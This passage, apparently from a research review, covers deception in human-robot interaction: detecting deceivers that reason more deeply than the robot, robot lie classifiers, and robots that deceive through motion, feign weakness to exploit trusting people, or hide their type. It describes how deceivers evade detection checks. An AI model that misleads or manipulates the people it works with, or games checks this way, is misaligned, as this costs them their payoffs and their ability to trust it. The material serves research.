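Here $q_j$ is the radius that the latest data supports, and $\pi_j$ and $\pi_{j+1}$ are the robot's old and new plans. The constant $s$ is the most a person's path can shift per unit of change in the plan. In a second simulation, a drone flying among five others began with a radius of 8 metres. The first batch of data supported 1.31 metres, but the allowance kept the radius at 3.82 metres. It fell to about 1 metre after five updates, and the zones still contained the real paths in more than 90% of runs.

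Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call the problem *endogenous distribution shift*, meaning that the robot's own policy changes the data. They recalibrate repeatedly and blend each new margin with the old one. In a simulation with three vehicles, margins from a single calibration failed to contain the vehicles' real positions 40.4% of the time, against a target of 10%. Repeated calibration reduced this to 11%, and retraining the predictor each time reduced it to 7.1%. With two vehicles, the margins from a single calibration were too cautious. They failed only 0.3% of the time against a target of 15%, and the vehicles sometimes deadlocked as a result.

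No simulated agent in either paper was trying to deceive anyone. Both methods also assume that people's behaviour changes smoothly as the robot's policy changes, which may not be true of strategic people. In the merge example, all cautious drivers start to gain from pretending to be pushy at the same point, when the robot yields more than one time in three. A tiny change in policy could therefore cause a large change in behaviour, and no fixed allowance for behaviour change per unit of policy change would cover it.

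If a designer can list the likely deceptions in advance, another option is *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024), which seeks guarantees that hold simultaneously for several ways people might alter what a model observes, including not altering it. At the crossing, the list might include walking slowly before a dash and holding an ambiguous speed. The guarantee would not cover a deception that nobody had anticipated.

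Other methods adjust a safety filter while the robot works. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) continually recalibrate a learned filter. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) adjusts the robot's caution to its uncertainty about the person. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues object that guarantees from adaptive methods can hold only on average over time. A deceiver could exploit this by behaving normally in most encounters and deceiving the robot in one that matters.

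Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, show a limit on recalibration for predictors that a designer keeps retraining until the predictor and people's behaviour settle down together. The limit depends on *L*, which measures how strongly behaviour can shift when the predictor changes. If *L* is 1 or more, no method can guarantee accurate and informative predictions in every such setting, however much data it uses. If *L* is below 1, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − *L*)², so it is four times as much at *L* = 0.5 and 100 times as much at *L* = 0.9 as at *L* = 0. The requirement grows because feedback makes a small difference in how people respond to any one predictor 1/(1 − *L*) times larger by the time everything settles.

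In Mahrous and Di Pietro's example of strategic behaviour, *L* is high when people can easily change how they behave. Walking slowly for two steps takes a Segway rider almost no effort, so a car that becomes less cautious in response could be in the range where more data doesn't help. Their results don't apply directly to Hu's filter, but their remedy of reducing *L* instead of collecting more data is another reason to set the Segway's threshold to zero, even though this would slow the car. Pretending to be a pedestrian would then never make the car stop guarding against a rider, so riders would have less reason to pretend.

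## Detecting a deceiver who reasons further ahead than the robot

A car that learns by Bayesian updating can only move probability between the types of person on its list. A rider who goes slowly to fool the car exploits this limit. No type on the list describes someone who moves like a pedestrian until the car becomes less cautious, so the car can't infer that it is dealing with such a person, however long it observes them. But it may still be able to detect that the person's behaviour doesn't fit any type on the list.

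### Depth of mentalising

A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is a standard model of one agent acting under uncertainty. The agent keeps probabilities for the possible states of the world, updates them after each observation, and picks the action with the highest expected long-run reward. An *interactive POMDP* adds models of other agents to the state, so the agent also keeps probabilities for what others want and believe.

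Those others may have beliefs about the agent, which include beliefs about them, and so on without end. To make the problem computable, researchers cut the nesting off at a fixed level, as *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) explains. An agent at level *k* then considers every combination of a physical state and a model of the other agent from one level down:

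$$IS_k = S \times M_{k-1}$$

Here *S* is the set of physical states and $M_{k-1}$ the set of models. The level *k* is the agent's *depth of mentalising*. In the numbering used below, it starts at −1:

| Depth | Whom the agent models | Example at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Nobody | A rider who goes slowly because the road is wet |
| 0 | Agents of depth −1 | A car that infers a person's type from their speed |
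| 1 | Agents of depth 0 | A rider who goes slowly so that the car will take them for a pedestrian |
| 2 | Agents of depth 1 | A car that suspects slow movers of pretending |

If the depth-0 car tried to add the pretending rider to its list, its description of that rider would never end. The rider chooses a speed by simulating the car, so describing the rider requires describing the car and its list, which again contains the rider. The car can avoid this by moving up to depth 2, but it then behaves differently from the car that the rider was simulating, and a depth-3 rider can exploit the new behaviour.

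*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) concludes that an agent can't correctly infer the intentions of one that reasons more deeply than it does. A car that uses the Deception Game doesn't need to know anyone's intentions, but it still needs a way to notice a person who fits no type on its list.

### Passing as a random player

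Alon and colleagues simulated deception between agents that reason to different depths in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. Both keep their shares if the receiver accepts, and both get nothing if the receiver refuses.

The receiver has depth 0 and considers three types of sender. One makes random offers. The other two try to earn money, one wanting to keep at least 10% of each unit and the other at least 50%. The receiver benefits from refusing low offers from a sender who is trying to earn money, because that sender then offers more. Refusing has no effect on a random sender, so the receiver's best response to that type is to accept every offer.

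A sender of depth 1 can simulate all this, so it opens with a fairly high offer to pass as a random sender, then pays little for the rest of the game.

The opening offer largely determines what the receiver believes about the sender. If the sender's choices are as noisy as the receiver's, a money-minded sender would open with 0.5 about 0.4% of the time, and a random sender about 9% of the time. A receiver that starts with equal odds on the three types therefore becomes 91% sure, after a single offer of 0.5, that the sender is random. A drop to 0.1 in the next offer, which should raise suspicion, makes the receiver even surer, because a money-minded sender in this model repeats an offer once the receiver has accepted it.

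After that, the receiver has nothing left to learn. A random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers with equal probability, so every sequence of 12 offers has the same probability:

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{11}\right)^{12}$$

One offer of 0.5 followed by eleven of 0.1 is exactly as likely as a well-mixed sequence. A receiver in a signalling game would take into account the sender's reasons to lie, but a depth-0 receiver has no model of a sender with such reasons.

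In the simulations, the deceiver kept 40% more than the receiver expected when it wanted at least 10% of each unit, and 70% more when it wanted at least half. The receiver never stopped believing that the deceiver was a random sender.

### Checking whether any known type fits

Alon and colleagues' remedy, the ℵ-IPOMDP (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph), adds two checks and a defensive policy to the interactive POMDP. After each round, the agent does the following:

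1. For each type on its list, it simulates many sequences of actions that this type might have produced.
2. It compresses the observed sequence and the simulated ones with gzip, a common file-compression program. Repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones. The type passes the *typicality check* if the observed compression ratio lies between the δ and 1 − δ percentiles of the simulated ratios.
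3. It adds up the rewards it would have earned in each simulated sequence. The type passes the *reward check* if the agent's real total lies between the ω and 1 − ω percentiles of the simulated totals.
4. It rules out for good any type that fails either check.
5. If at least one type remains, it acts on its Bayesian belief as usual. If none remains, it switches to the defensive policy.

In symbols, a type θ remains possible after round *t* if

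$$f_t(\theta) = f_{t-1}(\theta) \wedge Z^1_t(\theta) \wedge Z^2_t(\theta)$$

is true, where $Z^1$ is the typicality check, $Z^2$ is the reward check and ∧ means "and". Nothing in these steps removes a rejected type from the Bayesian belief. An agent could therefore go on acting as if it faced a type it had ruled out, as long as some other type survived. A designer would probably want to correct this.

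Both checks detect the sequence that fooled the receiver. The offer 0.1 makes up 92% of the sequence, while a random sender would be expected to make it 9% of the time. The receiver's total is 1.6, while the expected total from a random sender is 6, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. The observed total is therefore four standard deviations below the expected one, and a random sender would produce a total this low in only about one game in 100,000.

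When each type's actions are independent of one another, the agent can count actions instead of compressing them. This version of the typicality check requires the observed frequency $\hat F(a)$ of each action *a* to be close to its expected frequency *F*(*a*):

$$|\hat F(a) - F(a)| \le \delta\, F(a)$$

Counting offers works badly over short encounters. In 12 rounds, a random sender uses only seven or eight of the 11 offers on average. An offer that never appears falls 100% short of its expected frequency, so any δ below 1 would reject nearly every honest random sender. Alon and colleagues therefore vary δ with the length of the game.

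### What the threat achieved

The defensive policy in the ultimatum game is a *grim trigger*. Once triggered, the receiver refuses every later offer, and both sides earn nothing. Refusing hurts the receiver too, and the policy works only as a threat. A deceiver that can simulate the receiver knows what will trigger the refusals and has a reason to avoid it.

With δ at 0.1 and ω at 0.3, the deceivers still posed as random senders, but they had to vary their offers and pay more. The ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. The deceivers eventually repeated themselves too often and failed the typicality check, which ended the cooperation.

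The receiver didn't necessarily earn more when the gap shrank. Alon and colleagues report that its reward stayed about the same as without the checks in some settings and fell by more than half in others. A receiver that plays only once and cares only about money can be better off being fooled.

The sender that wanted to keep at least half of each unit refused to engage unless the checks were loose. Random offers average 0.5, so this sender gained nothing by convincingly imitating a random sender. The sender content with 10% could still gain, so it kept playing.

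Alon and colleagues' zero-sum game shows the checks at a greater depth. Chance picks one of two games, which the players then play for 12 rounds. Each round, one player picks a row and the other a column, and the entry is what the row player wins from the column player:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
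| Game 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Only the row player knows which game they are playing, and neither player learns the payoffs until the end. A row player that doesn't reason about its opponent plays top in game 1 and bottom in game 2, because those rows earn more on average. A depth-0 column player can then infer the game from the row and choose the column where it loses nothing.

A depth-1 row player exploits this. In game 1 it first plays bottom, so the column player infers that they are playing game 2, chooses left and loses 4 points. The gap between the two players' rewards averaged 7 points. But a depth-2 column player expects the bluff and chooses right, so the bluffing row player loses 2 points.

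Alon and colleagues gave the checks to the depth-1 row player. With payoffs hidden, only the typicality check could work, and the row player used it to detect that the column player's choices didn't fit a depth-0 opponent. The row player then switched to the row with the best worst case, which is top in game 1. The column player's best reply was the column where it lost nothing, and both sides earned zero. The checks made the row player stop bluffing, but only because the safest row in this game happens to be the honest one.

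### False alarms

The same checks can also reject an honest sender. Alon and colleagues tried five values of δ and five of ω, with 50 simulated games per setting according to the text and 20 according to a figure caption. Strict settings often classified a random sender as an impostor. The receiver then refused everything and lost the money, since a random sender doesn't respond to refusals. No setting was best against all three senders tested.

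The size of the problem is easy to work out for the reward check alone, assuming that the receiver accepts every offer. The table compares two values of ω:

| | ω = 0.3 | ω = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One offer of 0.5, then 0.1 every time, fails in | Round 2 | Round 4 |
| Least a deceiver must pay over 12 rounds to keep passing | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| Truly random senders rejected by the end of round 2 | 79% | 10% |

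At ω = 0.3, a type passes only if the total lies between the 30th and 70th percentiles. A random sender falls outside that range more than half the time in each round, and one failure rules it out permanently. The looser setting takes two more rounds to catch the crude deceiver and reduces a careful deceiver's loss from 5.4 to 4.2, but it wrongly rejects far fewer honest senders. The number wrongly rejected still grows with each round, because each one gives honest senders another chance to fail.

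Even at a loose setting, the receiver can't distinguish deception from other surprises. A sender also fails the reward check if it gives the receiver an unexpectedly high reward, or if its habits differ from the receiver's model of them. Because the receiver models only agents exactly one level below itself, a simpler agent could in principle set off the alarm too. Alon and colleagues compare an oversensitive check to paranoia, and suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of fit so that a small mismatch doesn't bring full retaliation.

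### From simulated players to a crossing

Alon and colleagues got all these results from simulated players in two small games. Their agents had exact models of every honest type, which a robot on a road would not have.

The typicality check could nevertheless help at the crossing when a person moves at a steady 2 metres per second, which keeps the car's belief at even odds but isn't typical of either type. With the earlier illustrative averages of 0 and 4 and standard deviation of 2, nine observations that average 2 are three standard errors from both types. After about a second, the car could detect that the person's behaviour didn't fit either type well, although it still couldn't identify the person's type.

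That estimate is optimistic because it treats the nine speeds as independent. People tend to keep the speed they had a tenth of a second ago, so the car would need to watch for longer. It would also need realistic simulations of how pedestrians and riders move, including those who hesitate, look at their phones or change their minds.

Hu's inference classifier makes its prediction from the starting state, whereas a typicality check could run throughout the encounter. Deciding how the car should respond to an alarm is harder. Under a grim trigger, the car would never move again. Switching to the robust policy is the natural choice, but if false alarms were frequent, the car would lose most of the time it had saved by learning.

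### Robots that try to spot lies

Researchers have tested deception detection on real robots mostly in conversation, where the robot looks for signs that a person is lying. The usual theory is that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth, so liars answer more slowly and their pupils widen.

In *Can a Robot Catch You Lying?*, Gonzalez-Billandon, Aroyo and colleagues (2019) showed people films of two robberies and had them answer questions from a human and from iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. Each person told the truth about one robbery and lied about the other to protect a relative. When they lied, the 26 people in the analysis took longer to answer both interviewers, and their pupils were wider on average.

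The researchers then trained a classifier on response times, answer lengths, pupil sizes and eye movements. It was right 69% of the time on people who were not in its training data. It caught 82 of 100 lies but also labelled 44 of 100 true answers as lies. On 547 answers from a separate pilot study, accuracy fell to 63%. Accuracy was 73% when the training data included other answers from the same people.

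These tests contained about as many lies as true answers. If only one answer in ten were a lie, the classifier would catch eight of the ten lies in every 100 answers and wrongly flag about 40 of the 90 true answers. About five in six of the answers it flagged would be true.

Asking more questions could help. If each person either lies in all ten answers or tells the truth in all ten, a robot that accuses only those with at least seven answers flagged by the classifier would catch 91% of liars and accuse 9% of honest people. This assumes that the classifier's errors are independent, which is unlikely because an honest person who is nervous or slow to speak may look like a liar in every answer.

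iCub asked the questions in this experiment but did not detect the lies by itself. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses, and the researchers marked the start and end of each answer by hand because automatic software made too many errors.

Other studies report similar accuracy. Tonelli, Sciutti and colleagues (2019), in *Can a Humanoid Robot Spot a Liar?*, reached 75% accuracy using eye movements and response timing. In *Your eyes never lie* (Pasquali, Rea and colleagues, 2020), iCub played a magician who had to identify which of six cards a person was lying about. A simple rule based on pupil size found the card 71.4% of the time, compared with 16.6% by chance. That task is easier than judging a single statement, because the robot can rely on exactly one of the six descriptions being false and only has to compare them.

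Human lie detection is a low benchmark. In *Human vs Robot Lie Detector* (Pasquali, Gaggero and colleagues, 2021), online observers judged 20 videos of people describing drawings to iCub and were right 53.9% of the time. They did better on the videos that iCub had got wrong, which suggests that people and pupil measurements pick up different cues.

In later work, the result depended heavily on the kind of lie. In *Eye Movements as Indicators of Deception*, Foucher, de Leon-Martinez and Moro (2025) trained classifiers on data from people who revealed a card they had chosen, concealed it, or pretended to have chosen another. The best classifier distinguished revealing from concealing with 74% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 49% when pretending, the closest of the three to what a deceiver at the crossing does, was added as a third option. Guessing among the three would give about 33%.

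*Effects of deception on pupils, blinks, fixations, and response times* (Foucher and Huckauf, November 2026) reported a face-to-face version in which someone posing as a mind-reader asked people yes-or-no questions about their card. Honest answers took 1.1 seconds on average, compared with 1.9 for people pretending to have another card and 2.1 for people concealing theirs. Blinks and fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) did not differ. Pupils were wider when people concealed a card, but people who pretended had the same average pupil size as honest ones, even though both groups of deceivers gave false answers.

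Foucher and Huckauf suggest that pretenders found the question easier to answer because they had a specific card in mind. If so, the eyes of a liar with a well-prepared story may reveal little. Response time remains a clue, but a deceiver can rehearse answers or delay honest ones so that they take as long as the lies. Foucher and Huckauf note that deadlines for answering make these tactics less effective.

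Pupils are harder to control, but they also respond to light, surprise, interest and uncertainty, as *Truth and lies in your eyes* explains. A deceiver could therefore do mental arithmetic during honest answers so that their pupils respond much as they do during lies. A robot outdoors would also have to distinguish the effect of a lie from that of a change in sunlight.

None of these classifiers would help the car at the crossing much. A pedestrian doesn't wear eye-tracking glasses or answer questions, and pretending to walk normally may take very little mental effort.

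### Robots that learn whom to trust

A robot that meets the same people repeatedly can keep a record of whether they were right and ignore how they look when they speak. In *Would a robot trust you?* (2019), Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues gave this ability to Pepper, a humanoid robot, building on a 2016 model by Patacchiola and Cangelosi. They based their test of the robot on an experiment with 90 preschool children, in which only the five-year-olds learned to tell helpful adults from tricksters.

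A person hides a sticker in one of two places and tells the robot, Pepper, where to look. Helpers always tell the truth and tricksters always lie. Pepper recognises each person's face and follows their advice six times, recording whether the sticker was there. From these records it builds a separate Bayesian network for each person, which links what the person believes, what they say, what the robot believes and what it does.

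After this training, when a helper pointed to a place, Pepper assigned a 65% probability to searching there. When a trickster pointed to it, the probability was 35%, so Pepper looked in the other place. A second version, which treated misleading advice as if the person believed it, kept following the trickster, as the younger children did. Vinanzi and colleagues report these probabilities but no success rate over many trials with varied people, so their result can't be compared with the accuracy of the lie classifiers.

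Pepper also forms a first impression of strangers by sampling its memories of other people, giving less weight to older memories and more to surprising ones. In simulation, robots tended to distrust newcomers if they had mostly met tricksters and to trust them if they had mostly met helpers. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) reports that Patacchiola and colleagues later put a related model into the iCub robot and reproduced two psychology experiments, in which the robot had to learn the names of objects from reliable and unreliable informants.

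Everyone in the Pepper experiment was consistently helpful or consistently deceptive, but a deceiver who knew the method would give good advice first and lie later. Pepper's trust in a person turns negative only when bad advice outnumbers good advice, so someone who tells the truth in all six training trials can lie six times before the robot stops trusting them. The sender in the ultimatum game uses the same strategy, accepting lower payoffs to build a good reputation and then exploiting it.

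A deceiver can also exploit a robot's distrust. When there are only two hiding places, a robot that distrusts someone does the opposite of what they say, so a known trickster can fool it by telling the truth. The robot would be safer if it ignored an unreliable person's advice and searched for itself.

### What each detector needs, and how a deceiver would adapt

| Detector | What it needs | How an informed deceiver adapts | Who sets it off by mistake |
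|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality and reward checks | Good simulations of every honest type, and a reward to track | Varies its actions and takes only as much as the limits allow | People missing from the list, and honest people who behave unusually |
| Lie classifier | Spoken answers, examples of lies, and timing or eye measurements | Rehearses the lie, and slows down or concentrates during honest answers | Nervous, surprised or slow speakers |
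| Learned trust | Recognisable people, repeated meetings, and feedback on their advice | Earns trust before lying, or arrives as a stranger | Honest people who make mistakes |

How much a deceiver gives up depends on how it adapts. To keep passing the reward check at ω = 0.05, a sender has to pay at least 4.2 over the game instead of 1.6, so the check limits the damage even when it is never triggered. To earn a robot's trust, a deceiver has to perform as many helpful acts as the number of betrayals it plans, whereas rehearsing an answer takes almost no effort.

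A designer can use this difference when setting the alarm's sensitivity. If passing the check forces a deceiver to behave almost as well as an honest person, the robot can use loose limits and raise few false alarms. If passing requires little change in the deceiver's behavior, tighter limits will mostly catch honest people, because a deceiver who knows the limits can adjust to them, while an honest person doesn't know about them.

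## Checking whether the robot itself withholds or distorts information

A robot can mislead people even if nobody programs it to. In the Deception Game, the car's belief is part of the state, so an opponent that plans ahead learns to influence it. If a designer gives the robot a model of the *person's* belief and a payoff that depends on what the person does, the robot's planner will influence that belief in the same way, informing or confusing the person, whichever raises the payoff more. A reviewer therefore has to check what the robot leaves people believing, even when the robot's objective matches the person's.

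### When the robot wants the person to guess wrong

In the simplest case, the goals are opposed. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, studied a robot reaching for one of two objects while a person tries to guess which. Their model assumes that people expect efficient movement. The person judges each possible goal by how much of a detour the movement so far would be if the robot were heading there:

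$$P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) = \frac{1}{Z}\; \frac{\exp\big(-C[\xi_{S \to Q}] - V_G(Q)\big)}{\exp\big(-V_G(S)\big)}\; P(G)$$

Here ξ is the path from the start *S* to the current position *Q*, and *C* is the cost of that path. $V_G(Q)$ is the lowest cost of reaching goal *G* from *Q*, *P*(*G*) is the probability of *G* before the robot moves, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one.

For simplicity, this example uses distance as the cost, whereas Dragan and colleagues used squared speed. Two bottles, equally likely to be the target, each stand 10 units from the start. The robot has moved 4 units, to a point 6.2 units from the decoy bottle and 7.5 from its real target. That path is a detour of 0.2 units if the robot is heading for the decoy and 1.5 if it is heading for the real target. The weights for the two bottles are $e^{-0.2}$ and $e^{-1.5}$, or 0.82 and 0.22, so the person gives the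 real target a probability of only 21%.

The most deceptive path keeps that probability as low as possible throughout the movement:

$$\min_\xi \int P(G_{\text{actual}} \mid \xi_{S \to \xi(t)})\, dt$$

With two goals, the solution is an *exaggerating* path, which bends towards the decoy and swerves to the target late. Other objectives give an *ambiguous* path, which keeps the probabilities of the two goals as close as possible, and a *switching* path, which points to each goal in turn. Reversing the sign of the first objective produces a path that makes the target obvious early, so a robot that can communicate clearly through movement can also deceive with almost the same software.

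Dragan and colleagues tested the model in a series of user studies. They first asked six novices to draw deceptive paths for a dot on a screen, and the novices exaggerated in 67% of cases. Online viewers then watched part of a path and guessed the goal. The model's path, a novice's and a professional animator's all fooled more of the 234 viewers than a straight path did. Near the end of the path, however, 65% of the people who saw the model's smooth curve guessed the real goal, while the novice's path, which hovered around the decoy, continued to mislead viewers.

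In a comparison of the three strategies with 313 viewers, exaggeration was the most deceptive, followed by ambiguity and then switching. Many people who watched the ambiguous path said they weren't sure where the dot was going, but a surprising number were confident that it was "clearly" heading for one side, even though it was moving straight up the middle. So a robot that only withholds its goal can still leave some people with a confident false belief.

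The model also worked on a real robot arm, in a study with 120 people. Some of the people it fooled explained away the evidence. One viewer decided the arm had jerked left to adjust itself before moving right.

### What happens when the robot keeps doing it

If a robot always exaggerates its motion towards the decoy, people can learn to guess the other object. Dragan and colleagues treat repeated deception as a zero-sum game in which the robot's motion is either truthful or false and the person either believes it or doesn't. The robot wins if the person believes a false motion or disbelieves a truthful one. In equilibrium, the robot lies half the time, at random.

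An experiment with 51 people tested how well a robot could deceive them over six rounds. In the first round, exaggeration fooled everyone and ambiguity fooled about 40%. By the last round, ambiguity worked significantly better than constant exaggeration. A third group saw a mixture that was false in rounds 1, 2, 4 and 6 and truthful in rounds 3 and 5. The mixture caused more wrong guesses overall than exaggeration or ambiguity alone. Someone who always bet against the robot would have been right in four of the six rounds, but people still tended to believe it in the last round.

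Dragan and colleagues expect this advantage to disappear over many rounds, leaving the mixture and the ambiguous path equally effective. Motion that is false exactly half the time carries no information, and once people realise this, they can do at least as well as chance.

In *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception for Robotic and Interactive Game Applications*, Ayub, Morales and Banerjee (2021) extended the test of six fixed paths to 20 rounds. Their simulated robot could use the three deceptive strategies or an honest direct path. Each deceptive strategy also had a variant in which the robot turned back to the other target at the last moment. The robot chose at random for 30 of the 60 participants. For the rest, it used a Markov decision process, which based each choice on a summary of what the robot had already done. Each time the robot used a strategy, it shifted part of that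 strategy's probability to the ones it had used less, which avoided the runs of repeats that a random choice produces.

Participants moved a slider between the targets as they watched, and Ayub and colleagues measured its average distance from the true target. An error of 0 means the slider was always at the true target, 1 means it was always at the wrong one, and leaving it in the middle gives 0.5. The two groups did about equally badly for the first four rounds. After that, people facing the random robot improved, while the error of those facing the adaptive robot stayed near 0.5. The adaptive robot therefore kept people from learning to predict it but didn't keep them believing in the wrong target.

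All the participants whom Ayub and colleagues asked said the robot's movements were intentional. They rated the robot 6.1 out of 7 for entertainment and 2.2 for trust. The study had no honest robot for comparison, so it can't show how much of the distrust came from the deception. Still, 2.2 is low for a game in which nobody lost anything.

### Robots that exploit trust

Most robots that work with people share some of their goals. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) describes a robot and a person who both want plates on a table, though each would rather the other carried them. In each of two rounds, either can bring up to two plates, but they can't both carry at once. Each gets a reward of 1 for every plate on the table at the end, whoever brought it. Carrying *u* plates reduces the robot's reward by $\theta_r u^2$ and the person's by $\theta_h u^2$. The robot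 knows both $\theta_r$ and $\theta_h$, but the person has to infer $\theta_r$ from what the robot does.

A robot that isn't trying to influence anyone would bring two plates if the gain from doing so, 2 − 4$\theta_r$, were greater than the gain from bringing one, 1 − $\theta_r$. This is the case when $\theta_r$ is below 1/3. A *trusting* person, in Losey and Sadigh's sense, assumes that the robot chooses this way. If it brings one plate, the person concludes that plates are hard for it to carry and takes over.

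The table gives the results when $\theta_r$ is 0.2, $\theta_h$ is 0.25 and the person starts out fairly confident that the robot's cost is low. A *rational* person realises that the robot may be trying to influence them.

| Person | Robot brings | Person brings | Robot's payoff | Person's payoff | Person's estimate of $\theta_r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the robot's cost | 2, then 2 | Nothing | 2.4 | 4 | 0.2 |
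| Rational | 2, then 2 | Nothing | 2.4 | 4 | 0.22 |
| Trusting | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 | 0.43 |

Trusting the robot halves the person's payoff and leaves three plates on the table instead of four. The robot brings one plate because that is its best reply to someone who takes its actions at face value, though nobody told it to feign weakness. Suspicion doesn't always help. The same trick works on a rational person who starts out believing that the robot's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.5.

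Misleading someone doesn't always leave them worse off. In a second simulation, a robot and a person pushed a table towards a goal. The robot that modelled the person as trusting began by pushing the table the wrong way, which suggested it cared little about the goal, and the person took over. Both did better on their objectives than when the robot pushed towards the goal throughout. But if the simulated person didn't learn from the robot's actions, pushing the wrong way could waste effort.

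Losey and Sadigh also tested the idea with ten volunteers, who used a keyboard to help a virtual robot balance a pendulum. One version of the robot always helped. The other unbalanced the pendulum at the start to get the person more involved. A designer might want this in rehabilitation, where a robot that helps too much leaves the patient with nothing to do. People put in more effort with the second robot, but the pendulum stayed up for less of the time.

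The questionnaire results are more worrying. Participants were about equally sure that they could tell what each robot's goal was (5.5 and 5.1 out of 7, not a significant difference). But their agreement that the robot was trying to keep the pendulum upright fell from 5.6 to 3.5, although both robots had this goal. Participants formed a false belief without feeling less confident, so asking people whether they understand a robot is a poor way to find out whether it has misled them.

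### When both want exactly the same thing

The tower-building arm sometimes does best by hiding its type, even though it shares a single reward with the person and so seems to have no reason to hide anything. To find out when, Sagheb and colleagues model the work as a *stochastic Bayesian game*, which runs over several steps and in which one player has a type the other can't see. They call an arm *capable* if it can reach any block and *confused* if it can reach only the near ones. The person starts with known probabilities for the two types.

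Sagheb and colleagues define opacity by what the person believes when the work ends. A starting point, consisting of a physical state and initial odds, is *fully opaque* if the person ends with the same belief whichever type the robot is, no matter what the person does. It is *rationally opaque* if this holds for a person who always acts optimally. From a rationally opaque starting point, a person who makes a mistake may cause the robot to reveal its type.

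The optimal policies come from the value of each combination of state *s* and belief *b*:

$$V(s,b) = r(s) + \max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{N} b(\theta_i)\; V\big(F(s, b, a_{\mathcal{H}}, a_{\mathcal{R},i})\big)$$

The current reward is *r*(*s*), and *F* gives the next state and the next belief. The choice *a* contains one action for the person, $a_{\mathcal{H}}$, and a separate action for each robot type, $a_{\mathcal{R},i}$. The person doesn't know the robot's type, so $a_{\mathcal{H}}$ must be the same in every term of the sum. If the best choice gives every type the same action, the robot's action reveals nothing about its type. The equation has no term for honesty or secrecy, so the person's belief matters only through its effect on later rewards.

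Sagheb and colleagues solved the game for every starting point in two simulated tasks. Starting points that led to opaque behavior became more common when there were fewer steps, because the robot uses up steps revealing its type that it could use for the task. They also became more common when the simulated person learned slowly or forgot what they had seen.

### The block example, step by step

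A small version of the game illustrates both conditions. The team starts at 0.6 on a line, with a near block at 0 and a far block at 2. At each of five steps, the person moves the team's position by 0.2 in either direction or not at all. A capable robot moves it by 0.1 in either direction, and a confused one can only subtract 0.1. The team earns 1 for ending at the near block, 2 for ending at the far one and nothing anywhere else. The person thinks there is a 20% chance the robot is capable.

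| Plan | Robot is capable (20%) | Robot is confused (80%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head for the far block throughout | Reaches 2, earns 2 | Gets to 1.1, earns 0 | 0.4 |
| Head for the near block throughout | Earns 1 | Earns 1 | 1 |
| Move right once, read the robot's type, then choose | Earns 2 | Earns 1 | 1.2 |

The third plan works because there is just enough time. If the capable robot also moves right, the team is at 0.9 after one step, and four more steps of 0.3 take it to the far block. If the robot is confused, the team is at 0.7 and can get back to the near block. A person who can recognise the robot's type from one step should therefore explore, and the capable robot should reveal that it is capable.

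Yet Sagheb and colleagues find that the best robot here is fully opaque, with both types moving left from the start. The result differs because of how the person learns: in their simulations of slower learners, each revealing move changes the belief by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.1, a rightward move raises the probability that the robot is capable from 20% to 30%. The far block is worth twice as much as the near one, so the person needs to be more than 50% sure that the robot is capable before going on. At 30% they turn back and earn 1, the same as they would have earned by going left in the first place.

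They can't wait for more evidence, because a second step to the right with a capable robot would put them at 1.2, and the three remaining steps would bring them back only 0.9. Exploring would be worthwhile only if one move shifted their belief by more than 0.3.

In this example, the robot's opacity depends on the person learning slowly. With one step fewer, even a capable robot and a person pulling together could reach only 1.8, so knowing the robot's type would be useless and both types should go left whatever kind of learner is watching.

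The starting position also determines which kind of opacity results. With a start at 0.6, once the capable robot has moved left, the far block is out of reach even if the person moves right. With a start at 1.0, the block is still within reach, so if the person mistakenly moves right, the capable robot has a reason to turn round and help. Doing so reveals its type, so this start is rationally but not fully opaque.

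This analysis assumes that the robot can communicate only by moving. If a capable robot could show its type on a screen before starting, the team would average 1.2 without using any steps to explore. The person would have no reason to doubt the message, because the person and the robot have the same payoff. Designers may therefore do better to display the robot's type than to rely on either kind of motion.

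### Do real teams do better with an opaque robot?

Sagheb and colleagues tested this with 43 people in two studies. Each study compared a robot that followed the optimal policy, which was opaque in these tasks, with a transparent robot whose reward included a bonus for actions that revealed its type.

Thirty online participants shared control of a simulated car for three steps at a time while it passed another vehicle, turned or parked. Teams scored higher overall with the opaque partner. The difference was significant for passing and turning, but Sagheb and colleagues do not report a significant difference for parking. Most participants said they liked sharing control with the two cars about equally.

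The other 13 people each built eight towers with a real robot arm and earned a bonus for good ones. After each tower, they guessed whether the arm was capable or confused. They were right 75% of the time with the transparent arm and 48% with the opaque one, which is no better than chance. They still scored higher with the opaque arm (*p* < 0.001), and again showed no clear preference for either arm.

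The scoring explains much of this. The team gained 0.5 when the person and the arm added the same kind of block and lost 0.5 when they didn't, while each tall block added only 0.1. Counting size alone, two small blocks were worth 0.5, two tall ones 0.7 and a mismatch −0.4. If the arm was sure to match a small block, a person should have tried a tall one only when at least 82% sure that the arm would match that too. The opaque arm was easy to match because it chose the same block whatever its type. People may have done well because the arm was predictable, and not knowing its type may not have helped them at all.

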